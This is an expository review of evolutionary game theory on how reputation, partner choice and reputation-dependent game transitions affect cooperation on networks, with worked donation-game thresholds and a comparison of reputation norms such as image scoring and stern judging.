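# Reputation, partner choice and the payoffs of cooperation when interactions differ in value

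## Games, networks and reputation: the background

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviour spreads through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what everyone else does. Cooperation is a long-standing puzzle in the field because cooperators give something up so that others gain. If people copy whoever does well, those who accept help without giving any should spread until no helpers remain. One possible solution is reputation, meaning information available to others about a player's past conduct. It can make helping worthwhile by directing later help or business towards those who have helped before. The simplest models give every interaction the same value, but real interactions differ in value, and a good reputation often gives access to the more valuable ones.

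The online marketplace eBay lets a new seller list no more than ten items a month, worth no more than 500 dollars in total. The company reviews every account monthly and adjusts the limit based on the seller's sales volume and buyer feedback. Under *Limits on how much you can sell* on eBay's British site, sellers of items at risk of counterfeiting may qualify for a larger allowance if they have traded for at least 90 days and have good ratings.

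The seller's record here affects who deals with whom, because buyers read the feedback before deciding whom to buy from. It also limits how much a deal can be worth, because a newcomer cannot list a 600-dollar camera. Jiao and Przepiorka (2021) pooled 107 studies of peer-to-peer online markets and found that sellers with better reputations sell more successfully, though the size of the advantage varies by more than sampling error can explain. Lenders raise the stakes in a similar way when they start borrowers on small loans and promise larger ones after repayment. *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets* (2018) describes how a borrower can exploit this policy by repaying a series of small loans to qualify for a large one, then defaulting on it.

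### A game with a cost and a benefit

The donation game is the standard model of a single interaction. Each of two players can cooperate, paying a cost $c$ to give the other a larger benefit $b$, or defect, giving nothing. With $c = 1$ and $b = 3$, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 3.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
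|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | $R = b - c = 2$ | $S = -c = -1$ |
| Player defects | $T = b = 3$ | $P = 0$ |

By convention, $R$ is the reward for mutual cooperation, $S$ the "sucker's payoff", $T$ the temptation to defect and $P$ the punishment for mutual defection. Any game with $T > R > P > S$ is a prisoner's dilemma. Here, defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Defecting therefore earns one unit more whatever the partner does, but two players who both follow that reasoning get 0 each when they could have had 2 each.

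The same arithmetic holds for a large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If a share $x$ of the players cooperate, a defector earns $3x$ on average and a cooperator $3x - 1$. Defectors earn one unit more at every value of $x$, so their number grows while the average payoff falls towards zero. Any explanation of how cooperation survives has to drop one of the assumptions behind this result, usually the assumption that all meetings are equally likely.

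### Networks and imitation

In a network model, each player occupies a node and plays only with its neighbours, the players it is linked to. A player's degree, $k$, is its number of neighbours. On a square lattice, every player has four neighbours. A small-world network consists of tight local clusters joined by a few long links, so any two players are only a few steps apart.

A cooperator pays $c$ for each neighbour and receives $b$ from each neighbour who cooperates. With $k = 4$ neighbours, $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, a cooperator who has three cooperating neighbours earns $3 \times 3 - 4 = 5$, while a defector with only one earns 3. Cooperators can therefore earn more than defectors if they mostly meet one another, a tendency known as assortment. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) insist in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* that assortment is always the consequence of a mechanism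 and never the mechanism itself, so researchers need to establish how it arose. This matters for claims about reputation because a network alone can cluster cooperators, so cooperation in a model that has both a network and a reputation system may be due to either.

Links stay fixed in a static network, but players in a dynamic network can cut links and form new ones. This gives cooperators a second way to end up connected to each other, because they can cut their links to defectors.

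Strategies spread through these networks by imitation. In the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a function of the same shape in statistical physics, a randomly chosen player $i$ looks at one neighbour $j$ and copies that neighbour's strategy with probability

$$P(i \text{ copies } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left[(f_i - f_j)/\kappa\right]}.$$

Here $f$ is fitness, the score that determines how likely a player's strategy is to spread. In the simplest models it is the player's total payoff, though some models also count reputation, including the one in *Dynamic Evolution of Cooperation Based on Adaptive Reputation Threshold and Game Transition* (Yue, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). The constant $\kappa$ is the noise level. If the defector who earned 3 compares itself with the cooperator who earned 5, and $\kappa = 1$, the exponent is $-2$ and the defector switches to cooperation with probability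 $1/(1 + 0.135)$, or about 0.88. The cooperator, making the same comparison, copies the poorer defector with probability 0.12. The rule is designed to allow such mistakes. They almost never happen when $\kappa$ is 0.1, while at $\kappa = 10$ the defector's chance of switching drops to 0.55.

Much of the mathematical theory uses death–birth updating, in which a randomly chosen player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness. The same rule can describe social learning, in which a randomly chosen player gives up its strategy, regardless of its own payoff, and copies a neighbour chosen with probability proportional to fitness.

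In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) tested whether people revise their behaviour this way. They had 400 students play for real money in groups of 16, each group on a small lattice where every player had four neighbours. The Fermi formula fitted the students' imitation reasonably well, with a value equivalent to $\kappa \approx 0.83$ when payoffs are in euros. On that fit, a player has about a 65% chance of copying a neighbour who earned 50 cents more. But the students also changed strategy when no neighbour was playing a different one. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation a quarter of the time. Cooperators surrounded by cooperators defected at a similar rate, 28%, though that figure rests on only 45 cases. The Fermi rule alone cannot produce such changes, because it only lets players copy a neighbour's strategy.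 Models that leave out spontaneous switching tend to overstate how stable clusters of cooperators are among people.

### Two ways a good record pays

Theorists often classify every benefit of a good reputation as indirect reciprocity, which means helping those known to have helped others. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes two steps, in which A sees B help C and then A helps B. In an experiment by Milinski and Claus Wedekind, Swiss students could pay 2 francs to give another player 4, knowing that the recipient could never repay them. In seven of eight groups, the students who received money had, on average, more generous records than those who received none.

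In *The benefits of being seen to help others*, Roberts, Raihani and colleagues describe reputation-based partner choice as a two-stage process. Players build a reputation by helping where others can see it, then choose one another for a further relationship that benefits both sides. Of the several differences they draw from indirect reciprocity, the most important for modelling is whether rewarding a helper requires a sacrifice. In indirect reciprocity, A gives something up to reward B and so has a reason to keep it, whereas in partner choice A rewards B by picking B, which is in A's own interest. Indirect reciprocity also needs help that actually benefits someone, while a display of generosity can win partners even if it does nobody any good. When players compete to be chosen, the amount of help tends to escalate, because each has to look better than the next.

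An eBay buyer who prefers a seller with good feedback is choosing a partner. The buyer gives up nothing by doing this and expects a better deal. If the two keep trading and each responds to how the other has behaved, their relationship becomes direct reciprocity, in which the return comes from the person who was helped.

Roberts and colleagues think partner choice explains most real helping better than indirect reciprocity does. They argue that indirect reciprocity requires people to know one another's records, which is unlikely in large, fluid societies among people who will never meet again. The objection is strong for villages and cities but much weaker where a platform publishes everyone's history to strangers, so the balance between the two mechanisms may differ online. The categories also overlap, since some models of indirect reciprocity let donors select whom to help. For a designer,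 the practical way to tell them apart is to check whether the person who rewards good conduct loses anything by doing so.

### Games that differ

Neither mechanism, as defined so far, touches the value of the interaction itself. A population plays heterogeneous games when different pairs, or the same pair at different times, face different payoffs. In the mildest case only the benefit varies: one pair plays for $b = 3$ and another for $b = 10$, with the same cost and the same temptation of one unit. The difference can also go deeper, into the type of game:

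- In a prisoner's dilemma ($T > R > P > S$), defecting is the better reply to anything the partner does.
- In a snowdrift game ($T > R > S > P$), the better reply is the opposite of the partner's move, as with two stranded drivers who would each sooner shovel alone than stay stuck.
- In a stag hunt ($R > T > P > S$), the better reply is to match the partner, so cooperation is safe among those who expect it.

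The type of game matters because a rise in cooperation may come from a game that makes cooperating easier rather than from reputation. *Edge-based reputation promotes cooperation in simplicial complexes* (2025) simulates a population that plays two games and varies the temptation to defect in the second. When the second game is a prisoner's dilemma, cooperators can fall below half of the population, especially where players rely mainly on indirect rather than direct reputation.

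Prisoner's dilemmas also differ from one another. In the donation game, defecting gains $c$ whichever move the partner makes. In Milinski's textbook example, where the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 euros, defecting gains 2 euros against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Nowak and colleagues show that such differences can change the outcome on a network. In the donation game under weak selection, where the game has only a small effect on fitness, one strategy drives out the other. In a general prisoner's dilemma, the two may also coexist, or the winner may depend on which was more common at the start. A result derived for the donation game therefore may not hold for every social dilemma.

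A game transition occurs when past actions, reputation or chance move a pair of players from one game to another. Yue and colleagues base transitions on reputation, assigning each pair to a "high-value" or "low-value" game by comparing each player's reputation with the population average.

### What it means for cooperation to persist

Researchers say that cooperation "persists", "evolves" or "is sustained" in at least three senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

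In simulations the claim usually concerns the stationary share of cooperators, which is their proportion of the population once it stops drifting. Szabó and Tőke measured this share in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, using the imitation formula given above. They set $R = 1$ and $P = S = 0$ and varied the temptation $T$, which they write as $b$ (not the benefit $b$ of the donation game). With a temptation of 1.4 and noise of 0.1, cooperators made up 51.5% of the lattice. Their share fell as the temptation rose and reached zero at about 1.85. Once cooperators had died out they could not return, because there were none left to copy.

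Mathematical work on finite populations more often concerns fixation, in which one strategy takes over the whole population. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, place a single cooperator at random among defectors and calculate the chance that its strategy takes over. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage succeeds with probability $1/N$ in a population of $N$. Selection favours cooperation if the cooperator's chance is higher than that, which under death–birth updating happens roughly when $b/c$ exceeds $k$. Some authors instead compare the cooperator's chance with that of a lone defector among cooperators. Under either definition, a favoured strategy can still be unlikely to take over. In a population of 100 the $1/N$ benchmark is 1%, and a cooperator that beats it under weak selection still fails nearly every time.

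Experimenters mean only that the rate of cooperation does not decay from round to round, as it normally does. Traulsen and colleagues found that about 70% of their students cooperated at first, both in groups with fixed neighbours and in groups whose neighbours changed every round. Cooperation then declined over 25 rounds, with no significant difference between the two arrangements. The payoffs were 40, 30, 10 and 0 cents, which is the donation game with $b$ three times $c$ and ten cents added to every outcome. With four neighbours, a benefit of three times the cost is below the ratio the theory requires, so the result does not refute the theory. It does show that a network can fail to help people cooperate at payoffs an experimenter might well choose. Spontaneous switching also keeps some cooperation going even when nothing else sustains it, so a rate above zero late in an experiment proves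 little without a control group.

Reputation can keep contributions to a common pot from declining. Milinski describes an experiment in which groups alternated between contributing to a common pot and playing a game where a good reputation earned money. Contributions stayed at their high starting level for 16 rounds. They collapsed when the players learned that only the common pot remained, so a good reputation would no longer earn them anything.

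Anyone designing a reputation system, or judging a claim about one, does best to start with the size of the benefit relative to the cost, because if $b/c$ is large enough for cooperation to spread without reputation, the cooperation can't be credited to reputation. The next step is to choose what to record, since every later step depends on it. Reputation can then determine who plays with whom and, after that, how much an interaction is worth. Changing both at once makes it hard to tell which one caused an effect. Tests on people show whether the model's imitation rules led to wrong conclusions, and tests on language models and learning agents do the same for non-human populations. A system that passes these tests can still fail through faked records, widening inequality or groups that exclude newcomers.

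## Working out how large the benefit of cooperation must be

The usual baseline for judging a reputation system on a network is $b/c > k$, the rule that Ohtsuki and colleagues derived for a single donation game. If players' conduct also changes the game they play next, the required benefit can drop by half or more even without reputation. Anyone who compares a reputation system only with the single-game rule may therefore attribute to reputation a reduction that came from the changing payoffs.

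### One game with every neighbour

The rule comes from comparing a cooperator and a defector who compete for the place of a neighbour who has just died. The cooperator loses $kc$ and the defector nothing, while both receive $b$ from every cooperator around them, so the cooperator can win only if it has more cooperators nearby. It does, because players copy their neighbours and cooperators therefore form clusters. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated that, under weak selection, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among its $k-1$ other neighbours than the defector has. For example, if everyone has four neighbours and half the population cooperates, a cooperator has on average two cooperators among its other three neighbours and a defector has one. The cooperator therefore receives one extra $b$ and loses an extra $kc$, so it comes out ahead if $b > kc$.

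Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026) point out in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* that this derivation assumes an infinite population in which everyone has the same number of neighbours and no two neighbours of a player are linked to each other. Friendship networks often violate the last assumption, since friends of the same person tend to know each other. A newer method, coalescent theory, traces players' strategies back to a common origin and gives exact weak-selection results for any network. It needs so much computation that the largest population analysed this way in the literature has about 5,000 players, whereas a laptop can simulate 160,000. In smaller populations, the simple rule can set the threshold too low. When Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated 100 and 500 players, cooperation needed a benefit-to-cost ratio above $k$, but that was not always enough. The threshold exceeded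 $k$ by the most on networks where players differed in their number of neighbours, and by less in the larger population.

The required benefit also depends on how strategies spread. If an updating player can either keep its own strategy or copy a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness, the requirement rises to $b/c > k + 2$. Under birth–death updating, where a player reproduces in proportion to its fitness and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, no benefit is large enough. A cooperator then competes with a defector linked to it, so the defector receives a benefit from its own rival. This cancels the benefit the cooperator gets from having one more cooperating neighbour, leaving it with only the costs.

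Pairwise comparison, also called the Fermi rule, leads to the same negative result when selection is weak. Many simulations of reputation use this rule, so $b/c > k$ is the wrong baseline for them. When selection is stronger, cooperators can survive under the rule, as they did at moderate temptation on Szabó and Tőke's lattice.

### Conduct that changes the next game

In a stochastic game, players move between several games, and what they do now can determine which one they play next. Lloyd Shapley introduced the concept in 1953, and Hilbe, Šimsa and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, used it to study how cooperation evolves when players imitate those who do well. Their motivating case is a shared resource that deteriorates when people overuse it and recovers when they hold back. In the two-player version, cooperation always costs $c$ but yields $b_1$ in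 the better game and a smaller $b_2$ in the worse one. The players meet repeatedly and play the better game only if both cooperated in the previous round.

Players in this model can respond to the previous round. One strategy, win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both players did the same thing in that round and defects otherwise. Suppose $b_1 = 2$, $b_2 = 1.2$ and $c = 1$, and two players who follow this strategy are cooperating in the better game. Over three rounds each earns $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$. If one of them defects once, it earns 2 in that round. Both then defect in the next round and earn nothing, and in the third they cooperate again, but in the worse game, where each earns 0.2. The defector's total is 2.2 instead of 3. If the benefit had stayed at 2, the defector would have earned 1 in the third round, for the same total of 3 as without defecting. Defectors "lose out twice", as Hilbe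 and colleagues put it, because they lose the partner's cooperation and then part of its value when it returns.

In general the strategy is stable if $2b_1 - b_2 \ge 2c$, compared with $b \ge 2c$ when the game never changes. With the payoffs above, simulated populations moved to almost full cooperation, though neither game produced much cooperation when players repeated it on its own.

Hilbe and colleagues also tried all eight ways of assigning the next game according to whether two, one or none of the players cooperated. Players spent most of their time in the better game in six of them, but cooperated in only two. So a platform cannot show that its users cooperate just by reporting how many have reached the better terms. Cooperation also depended on how quickly defection led to worse payoffs. In a four-player version with five games, cooperation reached 90% when a single defection sent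 the group straight to the poorest game, compared with 15% when the payoffs never changed.

### Why a worse second game helps

All this relies on repeated play between partners who respond to each other. Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Game Transitions*, removed the responses. Their players sit on a network and either cooperate with every neighbour or defect on every neighbour, whatever the neighbours do. Each linked pair has its own current game, and again only mutual cooperation leads to the better one. Selection favours cooperation if

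$$\frac{b_1}{c} > k - \xi\,\frac{b_1 - b_2}{c}, \qquad \xi = \frac{k-1}{2}.$$

"Favours" here means that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector. Strategies spread by death–birth updating. If the two games are the same, the second term is zero and the condition reduces to the old rule.

Adding a worse game makes cooperation easier because it lowers the payoff of defectors who exploit cooperators by $b_1 - b_2$ and leaves all other payoffs unchanged. Only one player updates at a time, so in a large population nearly every pair is already in the game that its two strategies lead to. Two cooperators play the better game and get $b_1 - c$ each. A cooperator and a defector play the worse game, where the defector gets $b_2$ instead of $b_1$ and the cooperator gets $-c$, as it would in the better game. Two defectors get nothing in either game.

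The size of this effect on a network follows from a general condition for weak selection, $\sigma R + S > T + \sigma P$. The factor $\sigma = (k+1)/(k-1)$ gives extra weight to meetings between players of the same type because they are more common on a network than in a well-mixed population. Substituting $R = b_1 - c$, $S = -c$, $T = b_2$ and $P = 0$ gives the formula above.

On a network where everyone has 100 neighbours and cooperating costs 1, the benefit in a single game must exceed 100. With two games whose benefits differ by 1, the threshold for the better game's benefit, $b_1$, falls to $100 - 49.5 = 50.5$. Benefits of 51 and 50 are then enough, although either game alone would need about twice as much. A 2% difference has this effect because it has to offset the cost, which is just as large. If the difference is twice the cost, the threshold is 1 for every $k$, which any donation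 game exceeds.

Such dense networks are common. Su and colleagues cite contact data from a French high school where the average student had 36 contacts. Under the single-game rule, the benefit would have to be 36 times the cost. Adding a second game that is worse by one unit of cost would lower this to 18.5 times, which is still high, so a designer with ordinary payoffs would need a wider gap between the games.

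Pairwise comparison has a simpler condition, $b_1 - b_2 > 2c$, which does not depend on the number of neighbours or the absolute size of the benefits. With a cost of 1, benefits of 6.5 and 4 meet the condition, but benefits of 20 and 19 do not. When it is met, $b_1 - c$ exceeds $b_2$, so a player whose partner cooperates does better by cooperating too, and the pair is in effect playing a stag hunt.

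| How strategies spread | One donation game | Better game only after mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | $b/c > k$ | $b_1/c > k - \frac{k-1}{2}\cdot\frac{b_1-b_2}{c}$ |
| Birth–death or pairwise comparison | never | $b_1 - b_2 > 2c$ |

The consequence has to fall on the pair that caused it. Su and colleagues contrast their model with earlier ones in which the whole population shares one changing environment. If defecting is the better choice in every state of a shared environment, defectors win however the environment changes, because its decline hurts cooperators as much as the defectors who caused it. A marketplace that lowers everyone's trading limits after a rise in fraud is closer to the earlier models.

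### When the switch is unreliable

So far the switch between games has been perfect. Su and colleagues also let it be a matter of chance. Let $p$ be the probability that a pair goes to the worse game after mutual cooperation, and $q$ the probability that it goes there after one-sided defection. The inequality keeps its form, with

$$\xi = \frac{q(k-1)}{2} - \frac{p(k+1)}{2}.$$

The game that follows mutual defection does not appear, because two defectors earn nothing in either game. The four combinations of certain outcomes, again with 100 neighbours, a cost of 1 and a difference of 1 between the games, give these thresholds for $b_1/c$:

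| After mutual cooperation | After one-sided defection | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Better game | Better game | 100 |
| Better game | Worse game | 50.5 |
| Worse game | Better game | 150.5 |
| Worse game | Worse game | 101 |

Rewarding exploitation harms cooperation about as much as punishing exploitation helps it. In the last row, the pair plays the worse game whatever happens, so the old rule applied to $b_2$ gives the threshold.

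Su and colleagues treat $p$ and $q$ as features of a changing environment. Suppose instead that a platform assigns the game based on a record of the pair's last deal. Then $q$ is the share of one-sided defections recorded as bad, and $p$ is the share of honest deals wrongly recorded as bad. The model contains no such record, so the numbers below illustrate only how sensitive the threshold is to each kind of mistake.

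In a network with $k = 10$ and $c = 1$, for example, the benefit in a single game would have to exceed 10. A better game with $b_1 = 5$ and a worse one with $b_2 = 3.5$ would therefore both fall far short on their own.

| Illustrative record | $p$ | $q$ | $\xi$ | Threshold for $b_1/c$ | Does $b_1 = 5$ clear it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switching, better game for all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | No |
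| Perfect | 0 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.25 | Yes |
| Misses half of all defections | 0 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 6.625 | No |
| Wrong one time in ten, both ways | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 4.75 | Yes, narrowly |
| A coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 10.75 | No |

In the third row, $\xi = 0.5 \times 9/2 = 2.25$, which gives $10 - 2.25 \times 1.5 = 6.625$. In the fourth row, $\xi = 0.9 \times 9/2 - 0.1 \times 11/2 = 3.5$, which gives $10 - 3.5 \times 1.5 = 4.75$.

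To sustain cooperation at these payoffs, a record that never accuses anyone falsely must catch about 74% of defections, while one that catches every defection can wrongly mark up to 21% of honest deals. If both kinds of error are equally common, each must stay below about 11.7%. Per unit of probability, false accusations raise the threshold by 5.5 times the difference between the games, and missed defections raise it by 4.5 times that difference. False accusations also lower the average benefit to honest players even when cooperation survives. With $p = 0.1$, two steady cooperators spend a tenth of their time in the worse game, and their average benefit is 4.85 instead of 5.

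When a coin toss decides the game, the game changes as often after good conduct as after bad, so the switching no longer deters anyone and the threshold ends up above the single-game figure. An experimenter can use this as a control, assigning the same mix of games at random to test whether a gain in cooperation comes from the link between conduct and payoff or from variety in the payoffs.

A benefit of 5 lies between 3.25 and 10, so in this example cooperation is favoured in the model because of the switching. If the benefit in the better game were 12, cooperators would be favoured even without switching. A designer can also fix $b_1$ at 5 and solve for the benefit in the worse game, which must be below about 3.89 for cooperation to be favoured with a perfect record.

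Records may also be updated late. In a variant that Su and colleagues call local transitions, a pair's game changes only if at least one of the two is competing for the empty place. For $k = 10$ this lowers $\xi$ from 4.5 to about 4.2, and the threshold with a perfect switch rises from 3.25 to about 3.70. Under pairwise comparison the necessary difference between the games rises from $2c$ to about $2.4c$. Slow updating of this kind harms cooperation much less than missing half of all defections.

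### Uneven networks and other dilemmas

Most of these results assume that everyone has the same number of neighbours. In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used coalescent theory to extend the analysis to networks of any shape. They test whether a lone cooperator's chance of taking over a population of $N$ exceeds $1/N$, the chance without selection, rather than whether it exceeds a lone defector's chance.

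One of their test cases is a scale-free network, where a few players have very many links and most have few. With a cost of 1, cooperation in the donation game there needs a benefit of about 9.92. When only mutual cooperation leads to the better game and the two games' benefits differ by 1, the threshold for the better game falls to 6.84, so benefits of 7 in the better game and 6 in the other are enough. Players in this network have roughly six links on average, so the single-game threshold is well above the roughly 6 that $b/c > k$ would suggest. Part of the gap may arise because Zhang and colleagues average each player's payoff over its neighbours, while Ohtsuki's model adds it up.

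Games that change also lowered the threshold for the donation game on five observed networks: grooming among 24 primates, proximity among 30 beetles, a karate club of 34, 32 women from one community in the 1930s, and 62 dolphins. They can help even in a complete network, where everyone plays with everyone and cooperation in a single donation game never succeeds, but only if the two benefits differ by more than three times the cost.

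In the snowdrift game, adding a worse game after defection raised the benefit that cooperators need. This happened on the scale-free network, where a single snowdrift game requires a benefit of only about 1.15, and on the observed networks. On a network of many triangles joined at a central player, with the games one unit apart, the threshold fell from 8 to 5.6 in the donation game but rose from 1.13 to 1.52 in the snowdrift game. Changing games also made cooperation harder in a two-player public goods game, where a contribution produces a benefit that both players share equally.

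Much of this reversal depends on who loses from the worse game. In the donation game an exploited cooperator receives nothing, so a worse game cannot hurt it. In a snowdrift game the driver who shovels alone still gets home, and in a public goods game the lone contributor still gets half of what it produces, so dropping to the worse game hurts the cooperator as well as the defector. A lone cooperator among defectors loses the most, because the worse game lowers its payoff on all its links. Each defector beside it loses only on its link to the cooperator, because two defectors earn nothing in either game.

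Zhang and colleagues compared a lone cooperator with a lone defector on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours. In this test, the second game made no difference to the snowdrift result, because the loss falls equally on both members of a pair in which only one cooperates and so cancels out. Two researchers using different tests could therefore report "harmful" and "no effect" for the same snowdrift model, and both would be right under their own definitions.

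Which payoff changes also matters. Zhang and colleagues tried keeping the benefit fixed and making cooperation less costly after mutual cooperation than after any other outcome. This made cooperation harder to sustain in both the donation game and the snowdrift game, because the higher cost falls on cooperators matched with defectors, while the defectors bear no cost. A marketplace would have the same problem if it responded to a bad deal by charging both parties a higher fee for dealing honestly.

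### Where the formulas stop

Weak selection is the assumption most likely to fail among people. In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, students copied a neighbour who earned 50 cents more about 65% of the time, whereas weak selection implies a rate close to 50%. On Wang and colleagues' lattice of 10,000 players, the population drifts and soon becomes all cooperators or all defectors when payoffs have little influence, but the two types coexist in a shifting mixture when that influence is ten times as strong. A threshold calculated for weak selection therefore does not give the share of cooperators under stronger selection.

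Zhang and colleagues simulated strong selection and found that letting the game change still helped cooperation in the donation game and still hurt it in the snowdrift and public goods games. On some networks, cooperators prevailed only when the game could change, and on others they failed either way. For weak selection, the researchers combine two games into one by averaging their payoffs, which they describe as an approximation.

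The result that only the difference between the games counts under pairwise comparison also requires a population much larger than both the benefit $b_2$ and the number of neighbours. With 100 players and $b_2 = 100$, Zhang and colleagues found that the difference has to be about $4c$, twice what the formula gives.

A check that does not depend on weak selection, or on imitation at all, comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it has received. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, let pairs of such agents play the same two donation games. How far an agent looks ahead depends on its discount factor $\gamma$, the weight it gives to the next round's reward relative to the present one. Always cooperating is stable if

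$$\gamma > \frac{c}{b_1 - b_2}.$$

An agent that defects once saves $c$ now but receives $b_2$ instead of $b_1$ in the next round, after which mutual cooperation restores the better game. Steady cooperation is therefore stable only if the discount factor exceeds $c/(b_1 - b_2)$, which is 0.67 in the worked example, where $c = 1$ and $b_1 - b_2 = 1.5$. When this condition held in the simulations, agents that started from defection consistently learned to cooperate in both games. If $b_1 - b_2$ is no larger than $c$, no discount factor below 1 is enough. A one-unit difference halves the threshold on a network with 100 neighbours, but it would not make steady cooperation stable for two learners of this kind, because they have no clusters of cooperators to help them.

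These agents can see which game they are in. Whether players should have that information is a separate design decision with no general answer. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) reports that in some two-game cases cooperation is possible only if players have precise information about the current game, while in others it is most common when they have none.

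In all these two-game models, a pair's next game depends on what those two players last did to each other. A reputation, by contrast, is visible to third parties, so cheating one partner can worsen the terms offered by the next. The difference matters less in Su and colleagues' model because players treat all their neighbours alike, so all of a defector's links to cooperators end up in the worse game. If a public record showed each player's last move, and the better game were open only to pairs in which both had cooperated, the pairs would be sorted in the same way and the formula would still be a fair guide.

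The match fails if reputation builds up over many rounds, if it counts directly towards fitness, or if the standard for a good record moves with the population average, as in the model of Yue and colleagues. It also fails if a record reflects something other than the player's own conduct. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) combine the same two donation games with a reputation that tends to rise with the number of cooperators around a player, whatever that player did. They report a substantial rise in cooperation, which they had to establish by simulation because $\xi$ depends only on the number of neighbours and the chances of moving between games.

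## Choosing what a reputation records

Any record leaves out most of what a player has done. Its designer decides whose conduct to record, how finely to grade it, and whether a large deal counts for more than a small one. A poor choice can give honest players bad reputations or let a defector benefit from a good one, even when the benefit of cooperation is large compared with its cost.

### The act and the person on the receiving end

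Theorists usually study these choices in a one-sided donation game, in which only one player, the donor, decides whether to help a randomly chosen recipient. The rest of the population then updates the donor's reputation by a shared rule, or norm. The simplest norm is image scoring. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) used it to show that selection can favour helping even if the same two players never meet again. A player's score goes up by one for each act of help and down by one for each refusal, regardless of the recipient's record, and donors help those with a positive score.

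Under the standing norm, which Robert Sugden had proposed earlier, everyone begins in good standing and loses it by refusing to help someone in good standing, but not by refusing to help someone in bad standing.

Suppose five players all start with good reputations, and each donor helps recipients with good reputations and refuses those with bad ones. For simplicity, image scoring here counts only a player's latest act. Ben then refuses to help Cat, perhaps by mistake.

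| Step | What happens | Image scoring | Simple standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ben refuses Cat, who is good | Ben turns bad | Ben turns bad |
| 2 | Ann refuses Ben | Ann turns bad | Ann stays good |
| 3 | Dan meets Ann | Dan refuses her and turns bad | Dan helps her and stays good |
| 4 | Eve meets Dan | Eve refuses him and turns bad | Eve helps him and stays good |

Ann did the same thing under both norms, but she has a bad name under image scoring and a good one under standing. Bad names also spread under image scoring, where one refusal has given four of the five players a bad name by the last step.

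Ann's refusal is the hard case because an observer who doesn't know Ben's past can't tell it apart from Ben's own refusal. If refusing a defector damages the refuser's reputation, players who care about their reputations will help defectors, and a bad reputation will then have no consequences. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes this as the "Achilles heel" of image scoring.

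Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, state the requirement exactly for a large population in which everyone shares the same opinion of everyone else. Let $g(X, A)$ be the chance that a donor ends up good after doing $A$ (helping, $C$, or refusing, $D$) to a recipient with reputation $X$ (good, $G$, or bad, $B$). Helping the good and refusing the bad is a donor's best policy only if

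$$[g(G,C) - g(G,D)]\,b > c \quad\text{and}\quad [g(B,C) - g(B,D)]\,b < c.$$

The benefit $b$ appears because a good name brings one donation, on average, before the player's next act replaces it. Under image scoring both brackets equal 1, so $b$ would have to be both larger and smaller than $c$. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, Ann does better by giving up 1 to help Ben and receiving 3 later. Under standing, she keeps her good name whether she helps a bad recipient or refuses, so that bracket is 0 and refusing saves her the cost.

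Four common norms differ only in how they treat acts towards bad recipients. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, set them side by side:

| Donor's act | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
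| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

Under stern judging, helping a defector is an offence. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that this norm emerged by selection and mutation in a model where groups compete as well as individuals. When reputations are public, stern judging sustains more cooperation than simple standing, image scoring or shunning, though simple standing comes close, according to *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*. Image scoring and shunning generally can't support cooperation rates above 50%. Shunning does badly because a donor who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether or not they help, so bad reputations spread.

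A rule can also consider the donor's own previous reputation. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched 4,096 candidates of this kind and found eight that keep cooperation stable, now known as the "leading eight". They include simple standing and stern judging. In all eight, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.

The drawback of these norms is that observers have to know a lot. Whether Ann's refusal was justified depends on Ben's standing, which depends on Cat's, and so on. Milinski points out that one missing link can make the whole chain useless, whereas a player with an image score of +15 still has a positive score if observers missed a few acts. He describes an experiment with groups of six and a seventh player whom the experimenters had secretly told to refuse every time. Donors who refused to help this player received help less often afterwards, and the drop was almost as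 large as image scoring predicts. These donors also compensated by refusing others less often, which would be pointless if they expected people to excuse them.

Yamamoto and colleagues asked 600 people in Japan to judge acts of helping and refusing to help. In one scenario, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. On a scale from 3 to 15, the median rating was 13 for helping a reliable worker, 12 for helping an unreliable one, 6 for refusing a reliable one and 9 for refusing an unreliable one. Ratings for refusing the unreliable worker clustered at 9, the midpoint of the scale, rather than splitting between people who excused the refusal and people who condemned it.

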